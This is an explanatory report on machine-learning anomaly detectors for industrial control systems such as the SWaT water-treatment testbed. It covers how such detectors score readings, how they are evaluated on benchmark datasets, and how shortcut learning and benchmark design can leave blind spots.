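# Shortcut learning and adversarial vulnerability in machine-learning anomaly detectors for critical infrastructure

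## What do these detectors watch, and how do they raise an alarm?

Water plants, power grids and pipelines run on operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment. Each site's industrial control system (ICS) runs the process with sensors, controllers, supervisory computers and actuators, which are parts such as pumps and valves that act on the process. An anomaly detector is a program that scores how far observed behaviour departs from expected behaviour and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Most detectors that researchers now propose rely on machine learning, so the expected behaviour comes from recordings of the plant rather than rules an engineer wrote by hand.

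Detectors are appealing partly because they only read data. Lamberts, Pennekamp and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of how researchers evaluate industrial detectors, note that plant equipment can stay in service for 30 years and often lacks the processing power for encryption. Adding a passive monitor is easier than replacing that equipment. They found 609 papers that propose a detector, 130 of them from 2021 alone. Reported results look excellent, with detection rates above 99%, but Kus, Wolsing and colleagues (2022), in *A False Sense of Security?*, doubt that such figures carry over to real plants. A detector can score well by using a shortcut, a decision rule that works on the benchmark but does not depend on how the process behaves. An adversary can then hide an attack in whatever the rule does not check. How easily that happens depends on which data the detector receives and what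 it computes from them.

### One reading, from the tank to the alarm

iTrust, a research centre at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, runs a small working plant for security research, the Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT). It purifies about 19 litres of water a minute in six stages, each with its own controller. Goh, Adepu and colleagues (2017), in *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment*, describe the layout, which is typical enough to stand for larger sites.

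In the first stage, for example, a sensor measures the water level in the raw-water tank, and a ring-shaped network carries the reading to that stage's programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (2018) explains that the PLC opens the inlet valve when the water falls to a fixed low mark and closes it when the water reaches a fixed high mark. A second, star-shaped network links all six PLCs to the supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, where operators monitor the plant and can change its settings. Once a second, the historian, the plant's data archive, records the tank level along with every other sensor reading and actuator state.

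The detector is usually the last stage in the data path. *No Need to Know Physics* (Erba and Tippenhauer, 2020) models a detector that analyses the data PLCs report to SCADA. A water-level reading therefore passes through the PLC and SCADA before it reaches the detector, and industrial protocols typically neither authenticate nor encrypt it on the way. A false value that enters before the PLC changes both what the PLC does and what the detector receives, whereas one that enters after the PLC changes only what the detector and the operators receive.

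Other positions are possible, and some are in use. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency published with eight other agencies, lists established and potential uses of AI at each level of a plant. Some modern PLCs run small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection. At the SCADA level, models may look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert the operators. Models that use historian data predict when machines will need maintenance. In the business network above, software can combine OT data with office IT data to detect threats. The list does not separate established uses from potential ones, and it gives no numbers. Commercial products do exist. Kaspersky's *SWaT testbed* page describes one that the company fitted to SWaT's process data. Public evidence from working plants is scarce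 because, as Lamberts and colleagues note, operators rarely share their data.

An anomaly is not always an attack. Abshari and Sridhar (2025), in *Cyber-Physical Systems Security*, a review of detection methods, give the example of a sudden rise in temperature, which could come from an adversary or from peak demand. Worn valves and drifting sensors also produce alarms, and the operator cannot tell the cause from the score alone.

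### Process data or network traffic

A detector of process data takes in a table like the historian's, with one row per moment and one column per sensor or actuator. A detector of network traffic takes in the messages between devices, and might use each message's sender, receiver, length, command type and the value inside. *Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (Umer and Jilani, 2022) lists many more inputs, from connections per second on the network side to voltage, current and phase angle in detectors for power systems. *Assessment of Cyber-Physical Intrusion Detection and Classification for Industrial Control Systems* (2022) reports that at one water-distribution testbed, the process record grew by one row a second, while the network record grew by an average of 2,633 observations a second.

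Neither kind of data can replace the other. Someone who scans the network for devices leaves traces in the traffic but not in the process data. A well-formed command that opens a valve at the wrong moment may look ordinary in the traffic, but the water level will show its effect, whatever route the command took. A detector that watches the level can only raise an alarm after the water has moved. Lamberts and colleagues traced citations among the papers that use public data and found 102 that work with process data, 81 that work with network traffic and only 19 that do both. Papers on process data and papers on network traffic rarely cite each other.

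### Labelled attacks or normal operation alone

The other main difference between detectors is how they are trained. A supervised detector learns from data labelled as normal or attack. Lamberts and colleagues give the example of a random forest that Perez and colleagues trained on messages in Modbus, a common industrial protocol. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each of which is a series of yes-or-no questions about a message, such as whether it is longer than a certain number of bytes or whether the commanded value exceeds a certain number. Training picks the questions that best separate the labelled attacks from the rest. The share of trees that classify a message as an attack can serve as its score, with one half as the natural threshold.

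A normal-only detector learns from a recording of normal operation, without examples of attacks, and flags departures from it. This suits real plants better than supervised training, because few operators have labelled attack data and none want to stage attacks on a live water supply. A normal-only detector might also catch kinds of attack that no one has recorded. However, Kus and colleagues report that on benchmarks, normal-only detectors generally catch fewer attacks and raise more false alarms than supervised ones. The training recording also has to be free of abnormal operation and varied enough to include the plant's ordinary changes of routine.

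### Four ways to compute a score

Normal-only detectors differ mainly in what they extract from the recording. Many end by computing a residual, the difference between a measured value and the value a model predicts or reconstructs.

**Forecasting** is the easiest to picture. The model takes the recent readings and commands and predicts the next readings. In the simplest textbook form, which Erba and Tippenhauer set out, two equations describe the plant:

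$$x_{k+1} = Ax_k + Bu_k, \qquad y_k = Cx_k + Du_k$$

Here $x_k$ is the state of the process at step $k$, $u_k$ the commands to the actuators and $y_k$ the sensor readings. Training estimates the four matrices from the normal recording; a neural network can replace them if the plant does not behave linearly. Suppose the tank level is 600 mm with the inlet open, and the model predicts 600.5 mm a second later. A reading of 600.6 mm would leave a residual of 0.1 mm, which is ordinary noise, while 640 mm would leave 39.5 mm, enough to suggest a problem. To set the threshold, the engineer runs the model on normal data that it did not train on and picks a value that the residuals rarely exceed. Many designs also add up residuals over time, because a reading that drifts slowly may never produce a large residual.

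**Reconstruction** uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then rebuilds the input from them. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (Nijsse, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses a plain one for water plants. On SWaT, the autoencoder takes a window of ten successive readings of each channel, five seconds apart, and passes them through a layer of 128 units to compress them to 24 numbers. A mirror-image network then rebuilds the window. Because 24 numbers cannot hold the whole window, the network can rebuild it only by exploiting regularities, such as water flowing when a pump runs. Training on normal data reduces the mean squared difference between input and output. At run time, that difference is the anomaly score, which should be higher for a window that breaks the regularities because the network rebuilds it less accurately.

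Their threshold is the 99.5th percentile of the error on clean held-out data, which is a common choice. Even if normal operation doesn't change, one normal window in 200 will exceed this threshold, or about 86 a day with a new window every five seconds. Because the score is an average across channels, a single badly reconstructed sensor among 40 adds only a fortieth of its squared error to the score.

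**Density or distance scoring** detectors store a description of where normal readings lie and measure how far away, or how improbable, a new reading is, without making a prediction. Erba and Tippenhauer describe PASAD, which Aoudi and colleagues published in 2018. It cuts the normal record of one sensor into short overlapping runs and treats each run as a point in a space with many dimensions. Singular value decomposition then finds the few directions that capture the sensor's regular behaviour. Projected onto those directions, the normal runs form a cluster. The score of a new run is its distance from the centre of the cluster, and the size of the cluster determines the threshold. Aoudi and colleagues tested PASAD on a simulated chemical plant, on SWaT and on a water-distribution plant in Sweden. PASAD handles each sensor separately, so two readings that contradict each other can both pass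 if each follows its own usual pattern. Density methods work the same way but use probability instead of distance, so readings that would be rarer in normal operation score higher.

**Rule checking** tests process invariants, relations between measurements that hold throughout normal operation. The plainest is conservation of mass: a tank's level can change only as fast as water flows in and out. Nijsse and colleagues write the residual of such a rule as

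$$r = \Delta L - \Big(\sum_j a_j F_j + c\Big)$$

where $\Delta L$ is the change in level over five seconds, the $F_j$ are metered flows, and the coefficients $a_j$ reflect the width of the tank. The constant $c$ absorbs leaks and sensor bias. A regression on normal data supplies the coefficients, and the program keeps only equations that explain at least 60% of the variation in the level. A second family of rules ties each pump or valve to a flow: when it is on, roughly its usual flow should pass, and when it is off, none. The tolerance for each rule is one and a half times the 99.9th percentile of its residual in normal operation. During one recorded attack on SWaT, the reported level of a tank sank by a millimetre a second while the flow meters showed the tank filling, and the residual left its band. Nijsse and colleagues use their rules to screen training data, but a live alarm needs the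 same arithmetic.

Engineers can also take rules from the design documents, but these rules are only as accurate as the documents. Umer and Jilani mention a water tank whose supplier specified an upper limit of 1,100 litres. The PLCs used the same figure, but the sensor data showed that the limit in practice was 900 litres. A rule based on the specification would have allowed levels between 900 and 1,100 litres, which the tank never reached.

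### Counting hits and false alarms

To grade a detector, researchers run it on a recording with labelled attacks and compare its alarms with the labels, usually sample by sample. Each comparison has four possible outcomes. The counts below are invented and assume that attacks make up 12% of the samples.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 attack samples | 900 true positives | 300 false negatives |
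| 8,800 normal samples | 100 false positives | 8,700 true negatives |

Recall is the share of attack samples that the detector flags: 900 of 1,200, or 75%. Precision is the share of flagged samples that are attacks: 900 of 1,000, or 90%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two,

$$F_1 = \frac{2}{1/\text{precision} + 1/\text{recall}}$$

which comes to about 82%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two ingredients, so a detector cannot make up for a dismal recall with perfect precision. The false-positive rate is the share of normal samples that the detector flags, here 100 of 8,800, or 1.1%.

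Accuracy, the share of all samples that the detector gets right, is a poor measure because a program that never raised an alarm would still reach 88% on these counts. Erba and Tippenhauer prefer recall because the imbalance between normal and attack samples does not distort it.

At one sample a second, a false-positive rate of 1.1% means about 980 flagged seconds on a day when nothing is wrong. Precision depends on how common attacks are. If attacks filled 0.12% of the samples instead of 12%, the same detector's precision would fall from 90% to about 7%, with recall and the false-positive rate unchanged. Attacks are far rarer in a real plant than in any benchmark. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also lowers recall.

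### The standard recordings

Five datasets supply most of the evidence on these detectors. SWaT, WADI and HAI come from physical or partly physical testbeds. WADI is SWaT's sister plant for water distribution (iTrust, *Water Distribution (WaDi)*), and HAI joins a boiler, a steam turbine and water treatment to a simulation of power generation. BATADAL comes from a simulation of a city's water network with seven tanks and 11 pumps. The fifth dataset contains Modbus messages from Mississippi State University's miniature gas pipeline, which has one pressure sensor, a pump and a release valve. *A New SCADA Dataset for Intrusion Detection System Research* (Turnipseed, 2015) introduced it to replace an earlier dataset that had proved unsuitable for intrusion detection research.

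| Dataset | Duration | Size | Attacks | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT (2015) | 7 normal days, 4 with attacks | 946,722 records of 51 channels | 36 | Goh and colleagues |
| WADI (2017) | 14 normal days, 2 with attacks | 123 channels | 15 | iTrust |
| BATADAL | 365 days | one record an hour | 14 | Nijsse and colleagues |
| HAI | depends on the release | depends on the release | depends on the release | |
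| Gas pipeline (2015) | 4 days | 274,628 messages | 35 types | Kus and colleagues; duration as given below |

Sources disagree on how many attacks SWaT contains. Goh and colleagues count 36, of which 26 strike a single point in a single stage. *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) counts 35 because two of the 36 ran back to back and appear as one in the labels. iTrust's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)* page gives 41 for the same recording. *Intrusion Detection in Binary Process Data* (2020) also uses 41 but reports that 18 of them had no observable influence on the process, so the total depends heavily on what counts as an attack. This report uses 36 from here on, or 35 where a study merges the adjacent pair. Nijsse and colleagues find that WADI's 15 attacks similarly form 14 unbroken stretches of labelled data.

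The attacks altered messages between SWaT's SCADA system and its PLCs. One attack falsified the raw-water tank's level reading for 12 minutes, and the readings took nearly two hours to settle afterwards. According to *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis*, one attack lasted 598 minutes and every other lasted less than 30. *DKD-KAN* (2026) counts 54,621 attack samples and 395,298 normal ones, so attacks make up 12.14% of the data. At one sample a second, the 598-minute attack accounts for about two thirds of the attack samples.

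Lamberts and colleagues give the size of the gas-pipeline dataset as 214,580 messages including 60,048 attacks, but 214,580 is evidently the number of normal messages, because adding the attacks gives exactly the 274,628 that Kus and colleagues report. The four-day duration comes from *Anomaly-based Intrusion Detection in Industrial Data with SVM and Random Forests* (2019), which describes the pipeline as simulated, whereas Turnipseed describes traffic from the university's own laboratory system. The 35 attack types fall into seven categories, including false pressure readings and network scans, and each type occurs many times.

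According to *Between Zeros and Ones* (Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues, 2026), SWaT, WADI and HAI remain the usual benchmarks for process data. In the older literature that Lamberts and colleagues surveyed, the gas-pipeline dataset appears in 11.8% of papers and SWaT in 9.0%, well ahead of nearly all other public datasets. The gas-pipeline dataset suits supervised detectors, which need repeated attacks to learn from, but it has no separate stretch of purely normal traffic. SWaT suits detectors that learn only from normal data, because it has a week of normal operation before the attacks, most of which happen only once.

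## What is a shortcut in an anomaly detector?

The 2024 survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* mentions models that predict the quality of sheet-metal parts from sensor data. Quality depended on the force applied to the metal, but the models relied on production speed. Such a rule works only while speed and quality happen to be correlated.

When training data has labels, as it does for supervised detectors, researchers can define this fault formally. Let $Y$ be the label, here sound or faulty, and $A$ some attribute of the input, such as speed. *UNMASK* (2026), a study of text classifiers, uses the condition

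$$P(Y=y \mid A=a) \neq P(Y=y)$$

Suppose that 10% of all parts are faulty, but 30% of those made at high speed are. Speed is then correlated with faults. The applied force would be too, so the statistics alone cannot separate a spurious correlation from a useful one. *Navigating Shortcuts* therefore starts from a list of the features relevant to the task as its designers intend it. A correlation between the label and any feature outside the list is spurious, and it becomes a shortcut only if the trained model bases its decisions on it.

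Some spurious correlations exist in the world. For example, water birds appear on water more often than land birds do, so a program meant to tell them apart can rely on the background. Others come from how someone collected the data, such as when only the water-bird photographs carry a photographer's signature. A recording from an industrial plant can contain both kinds. Pumps may run harder on hot days, whereas a link between attacks and the one afternoon when researchers staged them exists only in the recording.

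Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* why training so often ends in a shortcut. Standard training minimises the average error over the dataset, which does not distinguish relevant attributes from spurious ones. If the spurious attribute is easier to learn, the model will tend to use it. If speed gives the right answer for 95% of the recorded parts, a model that uses only speed has an error of 5% but gets every exception wrong.

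### Why the definition fails without attack labels

This definition fails for detectors trained only on normal data, which can clearly learn shortcuts. Every training record has the same label, so $P(Y=\text{normal})$ is 1, both overall and among the records that share any particular attribute. The two sides of the inequality are therefore always equal, and by this definition the training data contains no spurious correlations for the detector to learn.

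A normal-only detector learns which inputs are common. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, define the set of anomalies as

$$\mathcal{A} = \{x : p^+(x) \le \tau\}$$

where $p^+$ is the probability density under the true law of normal behaviour and $\tau$ is a threshold. They note that this law is known in only a few settings, such as certain laws of physics. Elsewhere a detector has to estimate it from the recording, and whatever happened to stay constant during the recording becomes part of the estimate.

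*Invariant Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shifts* (Carvalho, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector for bank transactions, most of which take place during business hours. The detector may learn to judge transactions by their time of day, and so miss a fraud at noon and flag an honest customer who banks at night. *Red PANDA* (Cohen, Kahana and Hoshen, 2022) attributes the problem to the training data, which does not show which deviations from the norm matter. In its example, all the taxi drivers in a set of traffic videos are women and all the bus drivers are men. A detector of traffic violations would then probably flag a woman who drives a bus lawfully.

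Carvalho and colleagues split each input into two parts: $x_a$, which determines whether the input is an anomaly, and $x_e$, which reflects only the surroundings. They require the distribution of the detector's internal representation to stay the same when $x_e$ is set to another value. A shortcut in a detector trained only on normal data is then a dependence of the score on $x_e$ that the benchmark does not penalise, either because $x_e$ hardly varies there or because it varies along with the attacks. Someone still has to decide what belongs in $x_a$, although in a plant this is partly determined by physics.

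### A tank with a frozen level reading

Suppose a tank has a cross-section of 2 square metres. Water flows in at 0.01 cubic metres a second and the outlet is closed. In a minute the level should rise by

$$\frac{0.01 \times 60}{2} = 0.3 \text{ metres}$$

Now suppose the level reading freezes at its usual value of 1 metre, because the sensor has failed or because someone is replaying an old value. If levels between 0.5 and 1.5 metres are normal, a range check never raises an alarm, even though the real level passes 1.5 metres after 100 seconds. A mass-balance check finds a residual of 0.3 metres within the first minute, because the level should have risen by that much and the reading has not changed.

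Ruff and colleagues call this kind of anomaly contextual, because a level reading of 1 metre is common but one that stays constant while the tank fills is not. A detector that models each reading separately cannot represent the difference.

A three-variable example from Carvalho and colleagues applies well to the tank. Let $x_1$ be the reported rise over one minute, $x_2$ the rise implied by the flow meters, and $x_3$ the water temperature, scaled to be 0 throughout the training recording and 1 on a warm day. In normal operation, $x_1$ equals $x_2$, and both lie between 0 and 1. The frozen reading is the point (0, 0.3, 0), and an ordinary filling on a warm day is (0.3, 0.3, 1). Suppose the anomaly score is the distance to the nearest normal point in the training recording.

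| Values the detector keeps | Score of the frozen reading | Score of the warm day |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 0.21 | 0 |
| $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ | 0.21 | 1 |

With $x_1$ alone, the frozen reading looks like an idle tank. With $x_1$ and $x_2$, the detector gets both cases right. With all three values, the harmless warm day scores nearly five times as high as the frozen reading, so any threshold that catches the frozen reading also produces false alarms in warm weather. An engineer who raises the threshold above 1 to stop those alarms misses the frozen reading. On a benchmark recorded entirely in cold weather, the detector with the temperature input would score as well as the one without it.

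### Overfitting, changes in the plant and blind spots

Detectors also fail for reasons unrelated to shortcuts, and those failures need different remedies. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, sort decision rules by the tests they pass. An overfitted rule works on the training data but fails on new data of the same kind. A shortcut works on both and fails only on data that differs systematically from them. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures that followed this pattern but no better than random guessing on pictures that did not, because it had learned location instead of shape.

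An overfitted tank model might reproduce Monday's sensor noise to the millimetre, then produce much larger residuals on Tuesday, another ordinary day, because the noise is different. Engineers can detect overfitting by testing the model on a day held back from the recording, and they can often fix it with more data of the same kind. Neither step helps against the temperature shortcut if the whole recording comes from cold weather. Geirhos and colleagues observe that even very large datasets usually still contain opportunities for shortcuts.

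Changes in the plant, often called drift, can break a rule that was correct. If a maintenance crew installs equipment that takes up 0.2 square metres of the tank's cross-section, the same inflow raises the level by 0.333 metres a minute. A mass-balance check that still divides by 2 is now off by 0.033 metres a minute, and the engineer only has to change the 2 to 1.8. A shortcut is different because it was a poor rule from the start, and the change in the plant only reveals the flaw.

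Reliance on a shortcut can be hard to distinguish from a real change in what is normal, because either can make a detector perform worse when conditions change. *Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift* (2023), for instance, reports that natural variations such as new lighting or backgrounds can make existing image detectors ineffective. That drop alone does not show whether the detectors had relied on the old lighting or whether the new images required a new model of what is normal.

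A blind spot is a change in the inputs that matters to the plant or its operators but barely changes the detector's score. It can exist without any shortcut, as when a rule follows the physics but is too coarse. Suppose the tank's mass-balance check has a tolerance of 0.02 metres a minute, to allow for noise, and the tank starts to leak half a litre a second. The level then rises 0.015 metres a minute more slowly than expected, which is within the tolerance, so there is no alarm, although the plant loses 43 cubic metres of water a day.

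Shortcuts often create blind spots, though. If every attack in a benchmark pushes the tank level out of its normal range, the range check has perfect recall. That score depends on which attacks the benchmark includes, and it hides the range check's failure to detect the frozen reading.

### When is a statistical regularity good enough?

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if neither variable causes the other. A detector that avoided all such correlations would lose many useful ones. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives the example of tides and moonlight. Neither causes the other, but both depend on the phase of the moon, so moonlight is a fair guide to the tide and will remain one.

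Bell and Wang also examined the standards used to judge correlations in 287 machine-learning papers. The most common, used in 126 papers, was whether the correlation holds on new data. Relevance to the task was used in 104, harm in 80, whether a person would use the correlation in 53, and causation in only 12, with some papers counted more than once. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is a judgement about use and seldom a property of the data. They also note that no correlation holds under every possible change, so a claim that one will generalise means little unless the conditions are specified.

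Many useful regularities in a plant are not causal. Two pressure gauges on one pipe rise and fall together because the same pump drives both. If their readings diverge, an operator has good reason to investigate, and the link will last as long as the pipework does. A break in the habit of filling the tank at night is weaker evidence of a problem, because a new electricity tariff could end that habit within a week. How useful a regularity is in practice depends on what keeps it in place and whether anyone would tell the detector's owner when that changes.

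Whether a feature is a shortcut also depends on the detector's purpose. *Navigating Shortcuts* notes that the background of a bird photograph becomes the relevant feature if the task is to classify birds by habitat. Similarly, production speed may be a poor guide to the quality of a metal part but an essential input for a detector meant to catch tampering with the speed of the line.

*Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark for image classifiers, argues that context, which people also use, becomes harmful when it alone is enough to trigger a prediction while the object is absent. Applied to alarms, this means an unusual hour could reasonably add to a detector's score without being sufficient for an alarm. For security, it is worse if the detector treats an unbroken regularity as proof that all is well, because it can then miss an attack, whereas a false alarm over a broken regularity usually leads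 only to a wasted inspection.

### The Clever Hans studies

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to unintended gestures by the people around him. Researchers use his name for models that give correct answers using the wrong features. Most of this research concerned supervised models until Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, looked for the effect in detectors trained mainly on normal data.

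They used two image collections that come with a record of where each anomaly is. MNIST-C contains handwritten digits with distortions such as blur or stripes, and MVTec contains photographs of 15 kinds of products and materials, with and without defects. They trained three models on each collection: a density model, an autoencoder and a deep one-class model, which uses a neural network to convert images into features and measures how far they are from those of normal images. They then traced each anomaly score back through the model to individual pixels. This is simple for an autoencoder because the score is a sum of squared differences, and each pixel's share is its own squared difference.

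The Clever Hans score is detection accuracy minus explanation accuracy. Detection accuracy is the chance that a random defective image receives a higher anomaly score than a random sound one. Explanation accuracy is the cosine similarity between the map of pixel shares and the map of the true defect, which is 0 if they do not overlap and 100 if they match. The highest score for each model was on MVTec:

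| Model | Product or material | Detection accuracy | Explanation accuracy | Clever Hans score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density model | wood | 94.7 | 32.1 | 62.6 |
| Autoencoder | bottle | 95.0 | 25.9 | 69.1 |
| Deep one-class model | toothbrush | 96.4 | 20.4 | 76.0 |

One bottle photograph showed a large contamination in the middle, but the autoencoder's score came mostly from fine details near the edge. In wood, the ordinary grain contributed far more to the density model's score than the small holes that were the actual defect.

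These are the worst cases, and the measure is strict. A map that covers the defect but also spreads beyond it gets a lower score, and an error in the tracing method would also lower the detector's score. The scores show that detection and explanation often diverge, but not that the detectors would fail under new conditions.

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) tested that in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*. Their main detector, D2Neighbors, scores an image by its distance to the most similar training images. It reached an average F1 score of 0.92 on five MVTec categories. The researchers traced the scores and found that part of each came from very fine detail in irrelevant parts of the background. They then switched to a better program for shrinking the photographs, one that smooths out such detail. F1 fell to 0.80, and the share of defects the detector missed rose from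 4% to 26%.

The images had improved, but without the fine detail every anomaly score dropped, and many defects no longer reached the threshold. A new threshold might recover part of the loss. PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector that compares small patches of an image, fell from 0.92 to 0.85. There is good evidence that fine detail was the cause. When the researchers deliberately blurred the input, D2Neighbors scored 0.94 with the old program and 0.93 with the new one, and PatchCore scored 0.97 and 0.96.

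In the same study, researchers trained a COVID-19 classifier on top of PubMedCLIP, a network that learned to represent X-ray images by matching them to captions. They used older scans from a US government collection, all negative, and a newer collection with both positive and negative scans. Accuracy was 88.6% overall but 75.2% within the newer collection, where the classifier wrongly labelled 40% of the negative scans as COVID-19. PubMedCLIP had represented positive scans as similar partly because of text printed on them.

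### Does the fault lie in the data or in the model?

Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the effect in anomaly detectors mostly to the structure of the models, and they give a different reason for each. In data with very many dimensions, all distances become nearly equal. No neighbour then stands out, and the score of the density model reduces to roughly

$$s(x) \approx \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2 + \text{constant}$$

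where $\bar{x}$ is the average training image. Every plank differs from the average plank in its grain, which swamps a few small holes. An autoencoder may rebuild an unusual image as something far from any normal image, so that the difference between the two has little to do with the defect. It may also rebuild a large defect more easily than harmless fine detail. The deep one-class model discards information when it computes its features, including some in which a defect could appear. If this account is right, more training data of the same kind will not help much. Averaging the three models' scores helped somewhat, because their weaknesses differ.

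The 2024 study also compares networks that learn image representations in different ways. When the researchers put a logo on every picture in a truck-classification test, accuracy with CLIP, which learns from captions, fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. Accuracy with two networks that learn without captions barely changed. Text in a picture helps match it to a caption, so training on captions encourages a network to use that text.

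Data alone can cause a shortcut, however. Carvalho and colleagues trained six types of detector on pictures of water birds, 3,498 with land in the background and 184 with water, and treated land birds as anomalies. All six did noticeably worse on test images with water backgrounds than on those with land backgrounds. The researchers then added a training penalty for representing the two backgrounds differently, and the detectors nearly regained their original performance. The penalty works only if someone has labelled the backgrounds. In the X-ray case, too, the merged collections made the shortcut possible. The two explanations are compatible because the data determines which shortcuts are available, and the model's structure affects which ones it uses.

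### From images to sensor readings

Nearly all of this evidence comes from images. Many industrial detectors are autoencoders, and others measure distance from a normal cluster, so they share some of the structure that Kauffmann and colleagues blame. The argument about distances should apply less well to industrial detectors because their inputs can have far fewer values. A colour image of the size D2Neighbors receives contains 150,528 values, whereas ten successive readings of SWaT's 51 channels contain 510. The nearest plant equivalent of the new shrinking program might be a historian that starts averaging readings before storing them, or a replacement sensor with less noise. A detector that relied on the noise could then miss attacks, but the image experiments cannot establish how often that would happen.

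Kauffmann and colleagues expect their work to extend easily to time series, because similar tracing methods already exist for networks that process sequences. Deciding which inputs a trace should lead to may be harder. An annotator can outline a scratch in a photograph, but when someone falsifies a tank level, the controller opens or closes valves in response, which changes flows and levels elsewhere. A detector that reacts to one of those other channels may have found a real consequence of the attack, even if the label covers only the level sensor.

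## How do industrial datasets and scoring rules let shortcuts in?

Shortcuts in plant recordings are harder to spot than printed text on an X-ray, because most come from ordinary decisions about when to record, which attacks to stage, how to divide the data and which fields to keep. The usual scoring rules then make it hard to tell a detector that relies on a shortcut from one that has learned how the plant behaves.

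### Normal weeks and attack days

In SWaT and WADI, normal operation and attacks come from separate periods, so a detector trained only on normal data is trained on one period and tested on attacks from the other. The incoming water, the sensors' calibration or the operators' routine may have changed in between, and any such change can raise the anomaly score throughout the attack days. If the test includes the normal seconds between attacks, the higher scores cause false alarms. If the normal test data come from the earlier period instead, the change makes the detector look better because it helps separate normal data from attacks.

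In *PhaseNet++*, Bommireddy, Bandaru and colleagues (2026) tested an autoencoder on 2,080 windows held back from their normal data and 546 windows from a separate file of attacks. That file has 54,621 rows, exactly the number of attack seconds in SWaT, so the attack windows contain none of the normal operation before and after each attack. Telling two files apart can be much easier than noticing when an attack begins. The researchers set the threshold so that about 1% of normal windows would exceed it, but 5.3% of the held-back ones did, which suggests that normal operation varies considerably from one stretch to another. The 5.3% figure is rough, because the paper's precision and recall do not match its window counts.

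The boundary between normal and attack is also unclear in time, because the plant can take a long time to return to its normal cycle. A plot in *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (2019) shows that this took nearly two hours after a 12-minute attack on SWaT's raw-water tank. If the label ends with the attack, a detector that flags the whole disturbance is correct for only 9% of the seconds it flags. A supervised detector trained on such labels learns to classify the disturbance that follows an attack as normal.

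### Few attacks, many of them obvious

Wolsing, Thiemt and colleagues (2022), in *Can Industrial Intrusion Detection Be SIMPLE?*, reviewed 70 normal-only detectors, of which 63 used SWaT, 24 used WADI and six used HAI. All 70 relied on complex methods, mostly neural networks. Yet many of SWaT's attacks push a reading outside its usual range, hold it constant for too long or change it unusually fast. Wolsing and colleagues therefore built four simple checks, each of which looks at one sensor or actuator at a time:

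- whether the value stays between a minimum and a maximum
- how fast it changes
- how long it stays the same
- how often each value occurs

Each check's limits come from the range seen in normal operation, widened at each end by half the width of that range. For example, if a tank level ranged from 500 to 800 mm in training, the first check raises an alarm only below 350 mm or above 950 mm. On four datasets, these checks detected more attacks than the complex detectors did on average.

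None of the four checks can detect whether two readings agree with each other, so scoring well on these benchmarks requires no knowledge of how the plant works. The checks are still useful because they are easy to run and produce alarms that an operator can understand. Crude attacks may also be realistic. Wolsing and colleagues mention an incident at a Florida water plant where the setting for sodium hydroxide rose to about 100 times its usual level. But a high score on obvious attacks is weak evidence that a detector would catch a frozen level reading that stays within its range.

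SWaT also has only 36 attacks, so detecting one more raises the share of detected attacks by almost three percentage points. Because the attacks do not repeat, Lamberts and colleagues consider the dataset nearly useless for measuring how well a detector recognises a particular kind of attack.

### How the attacks behave in SWaT, WADI and HAI

Kampourakis and colleagues measured which kinds of behaviour the three benchmarks contain. They scaled the sensor signals by their normal mean and spread, cut the recordings into windows of 60 samples and computed five properties for each:

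- **Drift** is the slope of a straight line fitted to the signal, multiplied by how well the line fits.
- **Spike** is the largest change from one sample to the next.
- **Oscillation** is the share of steps at which the signal reverses direction.
- **Repetition** is how closely the signal matches a copy of itself shifted by 5 to 30 samples.
- **Switching** is how often an actuator changes state.

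For each property, they kept the value that only 5% of the plant's variables exceed. This table gives the median for normal windows, then for attack windows.

| Property | SWaT | WADI | HAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | 0.003 → 0.001 | 0.004 → 0.005 | 0.023 → 0.059 |
| Spike | 0.216 → 0.032 | 0.116 → 0.140 | 1.732 → 2.150 |
| Oscillation | 0.363 → 0.454 | 0.119 → 0.119 | 0.644 → 0.631 |
| Repetition | 0.906 → 0.795 | 0.938 → 0.938 | 0.945 → 0.948 |
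| Switching | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

In HAI, attack windows show stronger drift and larger jumps than normal operation. In SWaT, the typical attack window is calmer than normal operation, with jumps about 85% smaller, which fits attacks that freeze a reading. A detector that looked only for sudden jumps might do well on HAI, but it would rate SWaT's typical attack window as more normal than normal operation. WADI's attack windows differ little from its normal ones. Its repetition score is equally high with and without attacks, so the repetition that Kampourakis and colleagues describe as dominant in WADI reflects the plant rather than the attacks.

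One 598-minute attack supplies about two thirds of SWaT's attack windows, so the SWaT medians may mostly describe that attack. The method also ignores the one or two most extreme channels in each window. Most of SWaT's attacks target a single point, and such an attack registers only if it affects other parts of the plant.

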